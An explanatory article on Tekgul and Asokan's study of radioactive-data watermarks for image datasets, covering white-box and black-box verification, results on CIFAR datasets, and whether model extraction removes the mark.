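# Tekgul and Asokan on whether dataset watermarks reveal unauthorized training

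## What is a dataset watermark, and what did Tekgul and Asokan set out to test?

A dataset watermark is a set of small changes to some of the examples in a dataset, meant to leave a detectable trace in any model trained on it. The name comes from the hidden marks that publishers put in photographs and films to recognise copies. Watermarking a dataset is harder because the owner may never find a copy of it, only a neural network trained on it. The network consists of a few million numbers and contains no pictures, so the mark has to show in those numbers or in how the network behaves.

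Dataset owners want such marks because they share data without being able to see how it is used. An owner might pay to collect and label images, then release them under a licence that allows research but forbids commercial use. Later, a company (the model trainer) sells a classifier that recognises the same things. The trainer could have downloaded the images but denies using them. The owner cannot check the training files, which are on the trainer's machines. At best the owner can inspect the finished model, but more often can only send it images and read its outputs.

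*On the Effectiveness of Dataset Watermarking*, by Buse Gul Atli Tekgul and N. Asokan, tested whether a watermark could help settle such a dispute. Atli Tekgul was then a doctoral researcher in computer security at Aalto University in Finland. Asokan is a professor of computer science at the University of Waterloo in Canada who works on systems security. They presented the paper in Baltimore in April 2022 at IWSPA, an ACM workshop on security and privacy analytics.

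Tekgul and Asokan tested an existing image watermark, radioactive data, in the situation of an owner who wants to detect unauthorized training. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues had developed it at Facebook AI Research and the French institute Inria, and described it in *Radioactive data* (2020). They designed it to find out which data a model had been trained on when nobody was trying to hide it.

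### A direction hidden in the features

A typical image classifier has two parts. The feature extractor φ, a deep network, turns an image x into a list of d numbers, its features. For ResNet-18, a small standard network used throughout these experiments, d is 512. The last layer holds a weight vector wᵢ, also d numbers long, for each class i. The score of class i is the dot product wᵢ·φ(x), and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Geometrically, each weight vector is an arrow in d-dimensional space, and the score measures how well the image's features match that arrow.

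To make data radioactive, the owner picks a random, meaningless direction uᵢ of length 1 for each class, called the carrier, and keeps it secret. The owner then shifts the features of some images in that class along the carrier, without changing their labels.

The owner can edit only pixels, though, and needs a network to tell how a change in pixels moves the features. That network is the marker model, which the owner has trained on clean data; call its feature extractor φ₀. For each image x, the owner looks for an altered image x′ that makes the following loss as small as possible:

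L(x′) = −(φ₀(x′) − φ₀(x))·u + λ₁‖x′ − x‖ + λ₂‖φ₀(x′) − φ₀(x)‖

The first term falls as the features move along the carrier u. The second penalizes changes to the pixels. The third penalizes any movement in feature space, which discourages drift in directions other than u. In addition, no colour value may change by more than R. In the ImageNet experiments, Sablayrolles and colleagues set R to 10, λ₁ to 0.0005 and λ₂ to 0.01.

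The search uses gradient descent on the pixels, the same technique that attackers use to fool classifiers with imperceptible noise. It includes random crops and resizes because the mark has to survive these routine steps in training. The marked images had a signal-to-noise ratio of 42 decibels, which means colour values typically changed by about 2 levels on a scale of 255, too little for anyone to notice. The marking ratio is the share of images in each class that the owner marks.

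Somebody else then trains a model by ordinary methods. During training, each image of class i moves wᵢ towards its own features, and moves it further when the classifier's confidence in the right label is low. If the features of a marked image are φ(x) + αu, where α is the strength of the mark, each of these updates adds a little of u to wᵢ. The images' incidental features vary and partly cancel, but the contributions along u all point the same way, so they accumulate and tilt wᵢ towards the carrier. In a space of hundreds of dimensions, a weight vector from clean training is almost at right angles to a random direction, so even a slight tilt is noticeable.

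Sablayrolles and colleagues measured the tilt in a simplified setting, adding the mark directly to the features and retraining only the last layer. Even with half the images marked, the weight vectors had a cosine of 0.6 with the direction from clean training. The ordinary content of the images still dominates, which explains why the mark reduces accuracy so little. They also found a stronger tilt in classes with lower accuracy, which fits the mechanism, since images with uncertain labels affect the weights most.

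### Reading the mark from the weights

White-box verification tests for the mark by inspecting the suspect model's weights. The owner cannot compare those weights directly with the carriers because the trainer's feature extractor, φₜ, was trained from scratch, and its features need not correspond to those of the marker model's extractor, φ₀. Feature 17 in one network may correspond to feature 301 in the other, on a different scale. So the owner runs clean held-out images through both networks and uses least squares to fit a matrix M such that φₜ(x) ≈ Mφ₀(x). If the rows of W are the suspect's weight vectors, then Wφₜ(x) ≈ WMφ₀(x), and the rows of WM are those weight vectors expressed in the marker model's coordinates.

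The owner then computes the cosine between each translated weight vector and the carrier of its class. The cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model had not been trained on marked data. It is easy to calculate because the owner drew the carriers at random, so they are unrelated to the weights of a model trained without marked data, whatever the data or training method. The cosine between a random direction and a fixed vector averages 0 and has variance 1/d, where d is the number of features. With 512 features, the standard deviation is about 0.044, so a cosine of 0.1 is a little over two standard deviations above the mean, and p is about 0.01.

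The exact one-sided probability of a cosine of τ or more, for positive τ, is

p = ½ [1 − I(τ²; ½, (d−1)/2)]

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) includes a short proof of the two-sided form. To draw a random direction, take d independent Gaussian numbers and divide by the length of the resulting vector. Turn the axes so that the fixed vector lies along the first one. The cosine c is then simply the first coordinate, and (d−1)c²/(1−c²) follows the F distribution, a standard one in statistics, from which I(τ²; ½, (d−1)/2) comes out as the probability that c² stays below τ². Subtracting from 1 gives the chance of a larger cosine in either direction. Halving it leaves only tilts towards the carrier.

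In their 2020 preprint, Sablayrolles and colleagues mistakenly gave the tail probability as I(τ²; ½, (d−1)/2), which is the probability of the complementary event, a cosine between −τ and τ. For the example above, this formula gives 0.98 instead of 0.01. The error seems to be confined to the preprint, since the conference version reverses the two parameters, as the correct tail requires. Fernandez, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) print the two-sided tail correctly in *Watermarking Images in Self-Supervised Latent Spaces*. The experimental results cannot have come from the misprinted formula, which would have given strongly marked models p-values close to 1.

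One class rarely settles anything. The owner has a p-value for every class, however, and because the carriers are independent draws, so are the p-values of an innocent model. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine independent tests, adds up their logarithms:

Z = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ)

For a model that was not trained on the marked data, Z follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, and the combined p-value is the chance that such a variable exceeds the observed Z. A slight tilt that recurs in many classes can add up to very strong evidence. Suppose every class gives p = 0.2, which requires a cosine of only about 0.037 with 512 features. The combined p-value is about 0.04 with 10 classes, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and about 1 in 10 million with 100 classes.

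### Reading the mark from the answers

Black-box verification tests for the mark using only the suspect model's answers to queries. The owner sends clean images and their marked versions, then computes the model's loss on each. The loss is low when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The loss gap is the average loss on the clean images minus the average loss on the marked versions. If training has taught the model to associate the carrier with the class, the marked versions should be slightly easier to classify, so a positive gap counts as detection. If the model was not trained on marked images, the gap tends to be negative, presumably because altered pixels make an image slightly harder to classify.

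This requires much less of the trainer, who only has to let the model return probabilities along with its labels, but it also gives the owner much weaker evidence. A positive gap of 0.05 comes with no p-value, and Sablayrolles and colleagues acknowledged that there was "no rigorous hypothesis testing" behind this version of the test. They suggested that owners with unlimited queries could instead train a student model on the suspect model's answers and inspect the student's weights.

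### The ImageNet results

Sablayrolles and colleagues ran the original experiments on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They marked between 1% and 20% of the images, trained networks from scratch, and ran the white-box test. The table gives the base-10 logarithm of the combined p-value, so −4.85 means a p-value of about 1 in 70,000.

| Images marked | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 |
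|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.85 | −6.9 | −5.39 | −2.14 |
| 2% | −12.63 | −12.3 | −11.63 | −4.49 |
| 5% | −48.8 | −50.22 | −41.24 | −13.01 |
| 10% | below −150 | −131.09 | −138.36 | −33.28 |

The marker model was a ResNet-18, so the other three columns show the mark carrying over to architectures the owner did not anticipate. It carried over least well to VGG-16, where marking 1% of the images gave a p-value of about 0.007. Marking 1% of the images lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points, no more than the variation between two runs on clean data.

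The main result, detection with 1% of the data marked, depends on training with random crops, a common practice that exposes the network to many views of each marked image. When the experimenters trained ResNet-18 on fixed central crops instead, the base-10 logarithm of the p-value at 1% was −1.07, or a p-value of about 0.09, which is too weak to count as proof. For comparison, they tried membership inference, which predicts from a model's behaviour whether a particular image was in its training set and needs no mark. It reached −1.5 at 1%, but it relied on 50,000 similar images that the experimenters knew the model had never seen.

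They also tried a harder case, using a marker model trained on ImageNet to mark a different kind of picture, the scenes in Places205. With 10% of the images marked, the logarithm was −3.3, which is still a clear detection but much weaker than the −150 in the matched case.

Black-box verification did worse than verification with access to the model's weights. The loss gap turned positive only when about 20% of the training set was marked. Below that, the models did better on clean images than on marked ones, as a model that wasn't trained on marked images would.

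### From tracing to accusation

Sablayrolles and colleagues assumed a trainer who treats marked and clean images alike. They noted that analysing the feature space could reveal the carriers, and described the mark as "only resilient to blind attacks such as architectural or training changes". Their paper explicitly left defences against the mark out of its scope, but Facebook AI's announcement, *Using ‘radioactive data’ to detect if a dataset was used for training*, called the marks "extremely difficult" to detect and to remove. The main use it described was tracking data in large engineering pipelines, where the people who train the model also want to know whether a dataset was used.

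In their workshop slides, Atli Tekgul and Asokan noted that the inventors of radioactive data had not intended it for ownership disputes. In their threat model, the trainer obtains the dataset, uses it without authorisation and makes money from the resulting model. The trainer has all the marked images and can search them for anything odd. The trainer also chooses the training procedure, can try to remove the mark from the finished model, can refuse to show the weights, and runs the interface that the owner must use for test queries. The owner controls nothing after releasing the data and can rely only on secrets: the carriers, the marker model and the knowledge of which images are marked. A false positive, which wrongly indicates that a model was trained on the marked data, is also more serious in a lawsuit, where it would wrong the accused company, than in pipeline maintenance, where it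 would only annoy an engineer.

Atli Tekgul and Asokan judged the watermark by five requirements. Utility means that a model trained on the marked data is about as accurate as one trained on the clean data. Effectiveness means that models trained on the marked data can be detected, and integrity means that there are no false positives. Stealthiness means that the trainer cannot pick out the marked images. Robustness means that the mark survives attempts to remove it, including model extraction, in which the trainer builds a new model from the old one's outputs. These requirements can conflict, because a stronger shift along the carrier is easier for the owner to detect but also easier for the trainer to find.

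The main alternative at the time was the backdoor watermark. The owner adds a trigger, such as a small black-and-white square, to some of the images and changes their labels to a single target class. A model trained on these images behaves normally until it is shown the trigger, and then predicts the target class. To check whether a model was trained on the dataset, the owner queries it with and without the trigger and tests whether the trigger raises the probability of the target class. The effect is large, and the test gives a proper p-value without access to the model's weights.

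Atli Tekgul and Asokan objected that existing defences can identify and mitigate backdoor watermarks. They cited Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method that analyses a model to find a small pattern that makes it assign any image to one class. Radioactive data is harder to detect this way because its labels stay correct and its pixel changes differ from image to image. A trainer who inspects the data or has it relabelled will also catch wrong labels. Sablayrolles and colleagues had tried a backdoor that kept the correct labels, but the trigger had to be visible to work, and any random noise of the same general kind also set it off, so a positive result could not be tied to one owner's mark.

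Later in 2022, Li, Bai and colleagues, in *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark*, also objected that anyone who learns the trigger can dictate the model's answers. They proposed a backdoor that scatters the predictions over many classes. One version keeps the original labels and uses a different trigger for each image. This version meets the objection about labels and, they argue, evades detectors that look for one fixed pattern. But marking a tenth of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, lowered ordinary test accuracy from 92.5% to 87.0%. That loss might well deter an owner who has to hand out a useful dataset.

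Radioactive data looked like the better candidate in early 2022, but the evidence for it came from very large datasets such as ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes with roughly 1,300 images in each. The white-box test uses Fisher's method, which gives a clear reason to doubt that the test would work as well with only ten classes. Atli Tekgul and Asokan ran both tests on image datasets of 10 to 100 classes, some with only 500 images per class.

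## When does the watermark reveal training on the data, and when does it fail?

Atli Tekgul and Asokan ran their experiments on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, two standard datasets of colour photographs, each with 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR10 has 10 classes with 5,000 training images each, and CIFAR100 has 100 classes with 500 each. They also made three smaller datasets from CIFAR100, with 10, 30 and 50 classes, keeping 500 images per class.

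In their preprint *On the Effectiveness of Dataset Watermarking in Adversarial Settings* (2022), Tekgul and Asokan trained a clean ResNet-18 as the marker model for each dataset. They marked 10% or 20% of the images in every class, using the default settings of the public code for radioactive data, and then trained a new ResNet-18 on the marked dataset. They count a white-box p-value below 0.05 (a base-10 logarithm below −1.3) as detection.

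These conditions favoured the owner. The marker model had the same architecture as the suspect model and was trained on the clean version of the same dataset, and the trainer used the whole dataset without adding other images. The table rows with 0% marked are the marker models. The last column gives results for a modified white-box test, explained below.

| Dataset (classes × images per class) | Marked | Accuracy | White-box log p | Loss gap | White-box log p, using marked images |
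|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (10 × 5,000) | 0% | 87.3% | −0.48 | −0.275 | −0.48 |
| | 10% | 86.8% | −2.80 | 0.171 | −9.56 |
| | 20% | 86.0% | −1.84 | 0.260 | −12.10 |
| Small 10-class set (10 × 500) | 0% | 85.2% | −0.51 | −3.430 | −0.51 |
| | 10% | 87.0% | −0.48 | 0.022 | −0.39 |
| | 20% | 86.0% | −0.25 | 0.023 | −0.86 |
| 30-class set (30 × 500) | 0% | 76.7% | −0.36 | −0.667 | −0.36 |
| | 10% | 76.5% | −0.41 | 0.048 | −3.21 |
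| | 20% | 73.4% | −0.27 | 0.057 | −9.18 |
| 50-class set (50 × 500) | 0% | 69.8% | −0.40 | −0.992 | −0.40 |
| | 10% | 65.6% | −1.61 | 0.077 | −21.32 |
| | 20% | 65.8% | −5.78 | 0.172 | −26.18 |
| CIFAR100 (100 × 500) | 0% | 61.8% | −0.18 | −2.098 | −0.18 |
| | 10% | 61.6% | −4.89 | 0.277 | −72.11 |
| | 20% | 60.8% | −9.56 | 0.467 | −102.16 |

White-box verification failed in 4 of the 10 cases with marked data. The failures were on the small 10-class set and the 30-class set, at both marking ratios. Their p-values were between 0.33 and 0.56, which is what a clean model would produce.

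Black-box verification succeeded in all 10 cases, though the loss gap was barely positive on the small 10-class dataset. On ImageNet, black-box verification had been the weaker of the two tests.

The watermarks reduced accuracy only slightly. The largest drop was 4.2 percentage points, on the 50-class set, which was within the 5-point limit Atli Tekgul and Asokan had set.

Tekgul and Asokan report one number per setting, with no spread over repeated runs, and some of the numbers look noisy. Marking more of CIFAR10 should strengthen the evidence, but the p-value rose from 0.0016 to 0.015 when the marking ratio doubled. On the small 10-class set, the model trained on marked data was almost two points *more* accurate than the clean one. If runs vary this much, the weakest passes (CIFAR10 at 20% and the 50-class set at 10%, where p was 0.024) might not pass again if the runs were repeated. Szyller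 and Asokan (2022) repeated each training run five or ten times in a later study that also used radioactive data, *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*.

### Few classes, few images, or both?

White-box verification failed only on datasets with both 30 or fewer classes and 500 or fewer images per class. It succeeded on CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and the 50-class dataset. In their abstract, Atli Tekgul and Asokan write that verification is less effective when either number is that low, and in their talk slides they say that it fails. The rule in the slides would predict failure on all five datasets, because CIFAR10 has only 10 classes and the other four have only 500 images per class.

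The thresholds are also rough, because Atli Tekgul and Asokan tried no datasets with between 30 and 50 classes or between 500 and 5,000 images per class. The total number of training images would separate the failures from the passes just as well, since the test failed with 5,000 and 15,000 images and passed with 25,000 and 50,000. But total size can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 are equally large, and CIFAR100 gave stronger evidence with a tenth as many marked images per class.

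Part of CIFAR100's advantage is that Fisher's method has more classes to combine. With 20% of the images marked, CIFAR100's combined p-value is what 100 classes would give if each had a p-value of about 0.17. By a rough calculation, equally strong evidence in each class of the smaller datasets would have given combined p-values of about 1 in 200,000 with 50 classes, 0.0003 with 30 and 0.02 with 10. The 50-class dataset's actual p-value was slightly lower, at about 1 in 600,000, but those of the 30-class dataset and the small 10-class dataset were much higher, at 0.54 and 0.56. Those two datasets must therefore have had weaker evidence in each class as well as fewer classes to combine.

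One possible reason is that their classes were easier to tell apart. Sablayrolles and colleagues had found that the mark has less effect on the model in classes it classifies accurately, and accuracy rises from about 61% on CIFAR100 to 86% on the small 10-class set.

Another is the alignment step, in which the owner fits the matrix M that translates between the features of the two networks. Each row of M has 512 coefficients. CIFAR100 has 100 test images per class, so the small 10-class set would have only 1,000 images for the fit and the 30-class set 3,000, compared with 10,000 for the full dataset. These images also vary less. The features of a network that separates 10 classes differ mainly along a few directions, so the images provide little information for fitting M along the others, which contain most of a random carrier. CIFAR10 also has only 10 classes, but it has ten times as many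 test images and ten times as many marked images per class as the small set, which may be why it passed.

### Why more access gave a weaker result

Anyone who can inspect a model's weights can also run the model on images, so white-box access should never be a disadvantage. Atli Tekgul and Asokan called the result counter-intuitive and concluded that the original white-box test makes poor use of the access. That test never uses the marked images, whereas the black-box test measures the loss gap on them. The gap can therefore reflect anything the model has learned about those images, including things unrelated to the carriers.

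Memorisation probably contributes, although Atli Tekgul and Asokan don't discuss this. Neural networks fit their training images better than new ones, and can fit small training sets almost perfectly. The suspect model trained on the marked images but never saw the clean originals, which are nearly identical and which only the owner has. Even a model that had learned nothing about the carriers might therefore have a slightly lower loss on the marked versions, which would make the gap positive.

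The ImageNet results fit this explanation. A ResNet-18 has far more photographs to fit there and classifies only about 70% of new ones correctly. This leaves it less capacity to memorise individual images, which would explain the weaker loss gap.

Szyller and Asokan offer a different intuition, that marked images are harder than clean ones to fit and to classify with confidence, so a model trained on them does better on them than a model that was not. The clean models in the table do perform worse on marked images, with loss gaps from −0.3 to −3.4. But these models were also trained on the clean originals, and memorising those would lower their gaps too. In a real dispute, an innocent party's model would normally have been trained on neither version, so its gap could be closer to zero.

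An owner could test which explanation is right by adding the same carriers to new, unreleased images. If the gap stays positive on those images, the model has learned something general about the marks, whereas if it disappears, the model has only memorised the images in the dataset. Atli Tekgul and Asokan report no such comparison.

Memorising the marked images is still a sign of training on them, so the owner may not mind which explanation is right. But the explanation affects where the test can work, because a gap that depends on memorisation should shrink as datasets grow or when the training method limits what a model retains about single images. Szyller and Asokan expected that differentially private training, which caps the influence of each training example, would reduce or cancel the gap. This prediction doesn't settle which explanation is right, because the model can learn the carriers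 only from the marked images, and the cap would weaken that learning too.

### Aligning the features with marked images

Atli Tekgul and Asokan improved the white-box test by fitting M on the marked images instead of the clean test images. They reasoned that if a model has trained on marked images, its weights should line up with the features of those images, which would raise the cosines with the carriers. The change also addresses the shortage of useful data for the alignment, because marked images differ along the carriers and so show how the suspect network represents the directions the owner wants to compare.

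The evidence became much stronger. On CIFAR100 with 10% of the images marked, the log of the p-value fell from −4.9 to −72. The 30-class set, which the original test had missed, now passed at both marking ratios, and the number of cases that passed rose from 6 of 10 to 8.

In their slides, Atli Tekgul and Asokan say that the effectiveness of white-box verification "can be restored" in this way. They acknowledge in the paper that verification still failed on the small 10-class set, where the p-values were 0.41 and 0.14. The number of images may again be the reason. A tenth of that dataset is 500 images, fewer than the 512 coefficients in each row of M, so least squares has no unique solution. Marking 20% gives 1,000 images, which is enough for a unique solution but not for a precise one.

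Atli Tekgul and Asokan recommend that owners start with black-box verification even if they have the weights, because it worked more often. Owners can then run the improved white-box test to get a p-value that supports the verdict, or as a second check if the loss gap is negative. That p-value is the procedure's only measure of confidence, because the loss gap has no known false-positive rate.

### Is the improved p-value valid?

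The original p-value is valid only if, for a model not trained on the marked data, nothing else in the calculation depends on the carriers. Sablayrolles and colleagues state this assumption, which also applies to the matrix M that they fitted on unmarked images. Fitting M on marked images may violate the assumption, because the owner used the carriers to make those images, so M depends on the carriers even if the suspect model does not.

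This could make an innocent model look guilty. Row i of WM, which the owner compares with the carrier uᵢ, is the vector v that minimises

Σ (wᵢ·φₜ(x′) − v·φ₀(x′))²

over the images used for the alignment. In other words, v is the best linear prediction of the suspect's score for class i from the marker model's features. Suppose that class i is cats and that the suspect has never seen a marked image. It still gives marked cats a high cat score, because they look like cats. In the marker model's features, those cats also share a shift along the cat carrier, which the other classes lack. The regression can use this shift to predict the cat score, so v tilts towards the carrier although the suspect's own weights have no such tilt. Over 100 classes, Fisher's method could turn a small bias of this kind into a very low p-value.

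Only tests on clean models can show whether this happens in practice, because when the suspect and the marker model are the same network, their features are identical and M leaves them unchanged, whichever images the owner uses. The marker models therefore have the same value in both white-box columns of the table.

Atli Tekgul and Asokan checked only three other clean models, all trained on CIFAR10:

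| Clean model | White-box log p | White-box log p, improved test | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | −0.28 | −0.34 | −2.906 |
| AlexNet | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.168 |
| DenseNet-121 | −0.91 | −0.84 | −2.570 |

None of the tests produced a false positive, and the improved test barely changed the p-values. This check may not have used marked images, however. Its column heading is D_wm, the symbol for the clean originals, whereas the heading in the main results has a tilde over the D, which denotes the marked versions. If the heading is right, the check has no bearing on the bias. The missing tilde is more likely a slip, because Atli Tekgul and Asokan also drop it in their results on surrogate models, where they clearly mean the improved test.

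Even then, three models are very few. A test that wrongly flagged a third of innocent models would still clear all three about 30% of the time. The three models also had only 10 classes each, while the most extreme p-values come from CIFAR100, where a bias could accumulate over the most classes. The continued failure on the small 10-class set is slightly reassuring, since a strong bias might have pushed those models over the threshold. The original test had also detected the mark on CIFAR100 without help from marked images. The detection on CIFAR100 is therefore sound, but 10⁻⁷² should not be read as the probability of a false accusation.

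Decoys would give the owner a valid p-value. The owner would draw new carriers, mark copies of the same images with them and keep those copies private, then rerun the entire test on the decoys, including the alignment. If the model was not trained on the marked images, the real carriers are no different from the decoys, so the real result should be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If it beats 99 sets of decoys, the p-value is 0.01, however much bias the alignment introduces. Very small p-values would require many decoys, but a court is unlikely to need one as small as 10⁻⁷².

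### Other training settings

All these results assume that at least a tenth of the trainer's images carry the mark. A trainer who combines the dataset with other sources lowers that share. *Anonymity Unveiled* (2024), which presents a rival auditing tool, tested a later marking method on CIFAR100 with smaller marked shares. Detection succeeded every time with 1% of the data marked. With 0.1% marked, it succeeded only 20% of the time, or 5% if the model returned labels without probabilities.

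The way the model learns can matter as much as the amount of marked data. In *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels. The network receives two altered versions of each image, such as two different crops, and learns to give them similar features. Radioactive data assigns its carriers by class label, so it does not transfer directly to contrastive learning. Dai and colleagues instead adapted four backdoor attacks. To check a suspect model, the owner sends it varied images with and without the trigger and measures how similar the outputs are in each group. If the model has learned the trigger, the outputs are more similar for the images that contain it.

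They trained networks with four contrastive methods on CIFAR10 and on ImageNet100, a 100-class dataset with images of 224 by 224 pixels. Two of the marks, SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, worked on CIFAR10 but failed on ImageNet100. SSL-Backdoor pastes a small patch onto the image, and CTRL adds a faint pattern to its colours. Dai and colleagues attribute the failures to resolution, since the same patch covers a much smaller share of a larger image.

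CTRL's effect also depended on the training method. On CIFAR10, CTRL raised the average cosine similarity by 0.31 in a network trained with SimCLR but by only 0.007 in one trained with MoCo v2. The MoCo v2 increase was smaller than the increase in some models trained without the watermark.

The other two marks worked on both datasets and with all four methods when the model returned features or probabilities, but they were less reliable when it returned only labels. Noisy Alignment, which had the strongest signal, stitches pictures together, so anyone who looks at the images can see it. Dai and colleagues had just one marked model for each combination of mark, dataset and training method, so their results, like those of Atli Tekgul and Asokan, don't show how much repeated runs would differ. Still, SSL-Backdoor and CTRL failed on ImageNet100, which is the opposite of the pattern for radioactive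 data, whose white-box test did best on ImageNet and worst on small sets of tiny images.

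## Can a model trainer defeat the watermark?

A trainer who expects an accusation can alter the model after training to hide the evidence. In their preprint, Tekgul and Asokan tested one way to do this, called model extraction, in which a new model (the surrogate) is trained on the original model's answers. Thieves use extraction to copy other people's models, but trainers can also use it on their own. The surrogate isn't trained on the dataset itself, so the trainer might hope that it learns the task without the watermark.

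Tekgul and Asokan used Knockoff nets, a 2019 extraction method that queries a model with ordinary photographs unrelated to its task. They took 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, 100 from each class, and sent them to each of the ten marked models from their earlier experiments. They then trained surrogates to match the probabilities the models returned.

| Dataset | Marked | Accuracy lost (points) | Loss gap, original model | Loss gap, surrogate | Surrogate's white-box log p | Same, using marked images |
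|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 10% | 4.4 | 0.171 | 0.160 | −1.54 | −4.04 |
| | 20% | 5.6 | 0.260 | 0.240 | −2.33 | −3.26 |
| Small 10-class set | 10% | 1.3 | 0.022 | 0.034 | −0.15 | −0.56 |
| | 20% | 0.0 | 0.023 | 0.062 | −0.13 | −1.01 |
| 30-class set | 10% | 1.1 | 0.048 | 0.002 | −0.26 | −1.45 |
| | 20% | 1.4 | 0.057 | 0.071 | −0.91 | −1.49 |
| 50-class set | 10% | 6.5 | 0.077 | −0.020 | −1.19 | −1.76 |
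| | 20% | 1.8 | 0.172 | 0.143 | −3.35 | −3.82 |
| CIFAR100 | 10% | 6.9 | 0.277 | −0.033 | −2.62 | −8.28 |
| | 20% | 6.9 | 0.467 | 0.198 | −4.36 | −19.27 |

In the black-box test, the loss gap stayed positive for 8 of the 10 surrogates. The improved white-box test, which aligns the two networks with marked images, also detected 8, and the original white-box test detected 5. The black-box test and the improved white-box test missed different surrogates, so together they detected all 10.

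However, the evidence was much weaker than for the original models. On CIFAR100 with 10% of the images marked, the improved test's p-value rose from about 10⁻⁷² to 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is still very strong evidence. On the 30-class set, the two p-values were 0.035 and 0.032, which are too weak to convince someone who doubts the test.

The mark survives even though none of the ImageNet photographs carries it, probably because the features of any photograph point slightly towards or away from each carrier by chance. A marked model's weights tilt towards the carriers, so these chance components slightly raise or lower its scores. A surrogate that copies 100,000 sets of probabilities closely enough will pick up some of the same tilt.

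### Why did the black-box test miss two surrogates?

Tekgul and Asokan blame the two black-box failures on poor copies. Both surrogates were well below their originals in accuracy, and Tekgul and Asokan conclude that the mark survives extraction if accuracy does not drop significantly. (For the 50-class failure they print a loss of 4.72 points, but the accuracies they report, 65.64% and 59.17%, differ by 6.47.)

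CIFAR100 with 20% of the images marked does not fit this explanation. That surrogate lost 6.89 points, nearly the same as the 6.86 lost by the one that escaped detection, but its loss gap was still 0.198. The amount of marked data seems to explain the different outcomes. Extraction reduced the gap by about 0.3 in both cases, but the gap for the model with more marked images started at 0.467 instead of 0.277, so it stayed above zero.

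Good accuracy also doesn't guarantee a clear result. The surrogate for the 30-class set at 10% lost only about one point of accuracy, yet its gap fell from 0.048 to 0.002. The CIFAR10 surrogates lost around five points but kept over 90% of the gap. These ten runs don't support a simple rule linking accuracy to the gap, though poor copying may weaken the watermark.

The CIFAR10 result is also evidence about whether the loss gap comes from memorised images or from the carriers. The surrogate saw neither the marked images nor the clean originals, so it could not have memorised them, yet its gap was still 0.160. That suggests the original model had learned something general about the marks. Surrogates extracted from clean models would strengthen the argument by serving as a control, but Tekgul and Asokan report none. Such a surrogate could have a small positive or negative gap, in which case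 a gap of 0.002 would not be evidence of the watermark.

### Distillation on ImageNet

Sablayrolles and colleagues had already run a similar experiment in 2020 using distillation, in which a student network learns from the full set of probabilities that a trained network outputs. They distilled ResNet-18 models trained on marked ImageNet data and ran the original white-box test on the students. With 1% of the images marked, the base-10 log of the p-value was −1.58 (p ≈ 0.03), compared with −4.85 for direct inspection. With 2% marked it was −3.07 instead of −12.63, and with 5% marked it was −13.6 instead of −48.8. With 10% marked, the students still gave very strong evidence of the watermark, with a value of −34.

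So distillation reduced the test's evidence, measured by the logarithm, by roughly two thirds to three quarters. On CIFAR100, extraction reduced the same test's evidence by about half. The two experiments may not be equally hard, though, because the 2020 preprint does not specify which images were used to train the student models. If they were the marked training images, the students were trained directly on marked data.

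Distillation can also help an owner who cannot see the suspect model's weights. As Sablayrolles and colleagues had suggested, the owner can distill the model into a student and test the student instead. Tekgul and Asokan's extraction results suggest roughly how well this would work on smaller datasets, because the owner would follow the same procedure. The owner would need about 100,000 queries, and the suspect model would have to return probabilities, not only labels.

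### Could the mark identify stolen models?

Because the mark survived extraction, Tekgul and Asokan suggest also using it to detect copied models. If the dataset owner trains a model on the marked data and sells access to it, and a competitor extracts a copy, the owner could test the competitor's model for the mark. Many earlier model watermarks fail here because extraction changes the class boundaries they depend on. The alternatives have drawbacks too. Fingerprinting relies on quirks that a copy shares with the original, but the owner may have to train several reference models to find them. Dataset inference, which tests whether a model contains information from the owner's training set, reveals some of that set during the check.

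A black-box test for the mark also reveals images to the competitor, but perhaps only a few. For the CIFAR10 surrogate with 10% of the data marked, Tekgul and Asokan needed 50 marked images (1% of all those marked) and their clean versions. With 20% marked, they needed fewer than 10 of each. They argue that the competitor could not easily work out the marks from these images, since each carries a different pattern and keeps its correct label.

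But CIFAR10 is a favourable example because its surrogates had some of the largest loss gaps. The gap for the 30-class set at 10% was 80 times smaller. If losses vary about as much from image to image in both datasets, establishing a gap that small would require about 6,400 times as many images, and the 30-class set has only 1,500 marked images.

The idea does not seem to have caught on, even with Tekgul and Asokan. Three years later, in the talk *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses*, Asokan (2025) said that model watermarks in general "tend to be not robust" and called fingerprinting the promising approach. Asokan mentioned radioactive data only as an example of a technique that conflicts with other defences.

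### A trainer who holds the marked images

In a dispute over a dataset, the trainer has a complete copy of it, including every marked image, whereas a competitor who extracts a model has never seen the owner's dataset. The trainer's access creates two further problems for the owner.

The trainer might find the marked images and leave them out of training. Tekgul and Asokan require the watermark to be stealthy, but they report only a visual comparison of CIFAR10 images, and they concede that a viewer can recognise some of the marked ones. The marks look like random noise, so finding every marked image might be hard, but removing only some of them could still weaken the evidence. Sablayrolles and colleagues had noted that analysing the features might expose the carriers, but neither team tried it.

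The trainer may also recognise the owner's queries in black-box verification, by comparing incoming images with the dataset, and give unhelpful answers to any that match. The preprint raises this possibility and leaves it to future work. In their later conference slides, Atli Tekgul and Asokan report that detecting such queries takes 10% of the time the model takes to answer, a delay that a commercial service could easily accept. They also report that the owner can respond by perturbing the queries, up to a strength of 0.40, and still verify the watermark.

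The slides don't give the loss gaps after perturbation or the scale on which 0.40 is measured, and they don't cover a trainer who adapts to perturbed queries. Black-box verification, the test that worked on every dataset, is also the one that depends on the trainer answering honestly.

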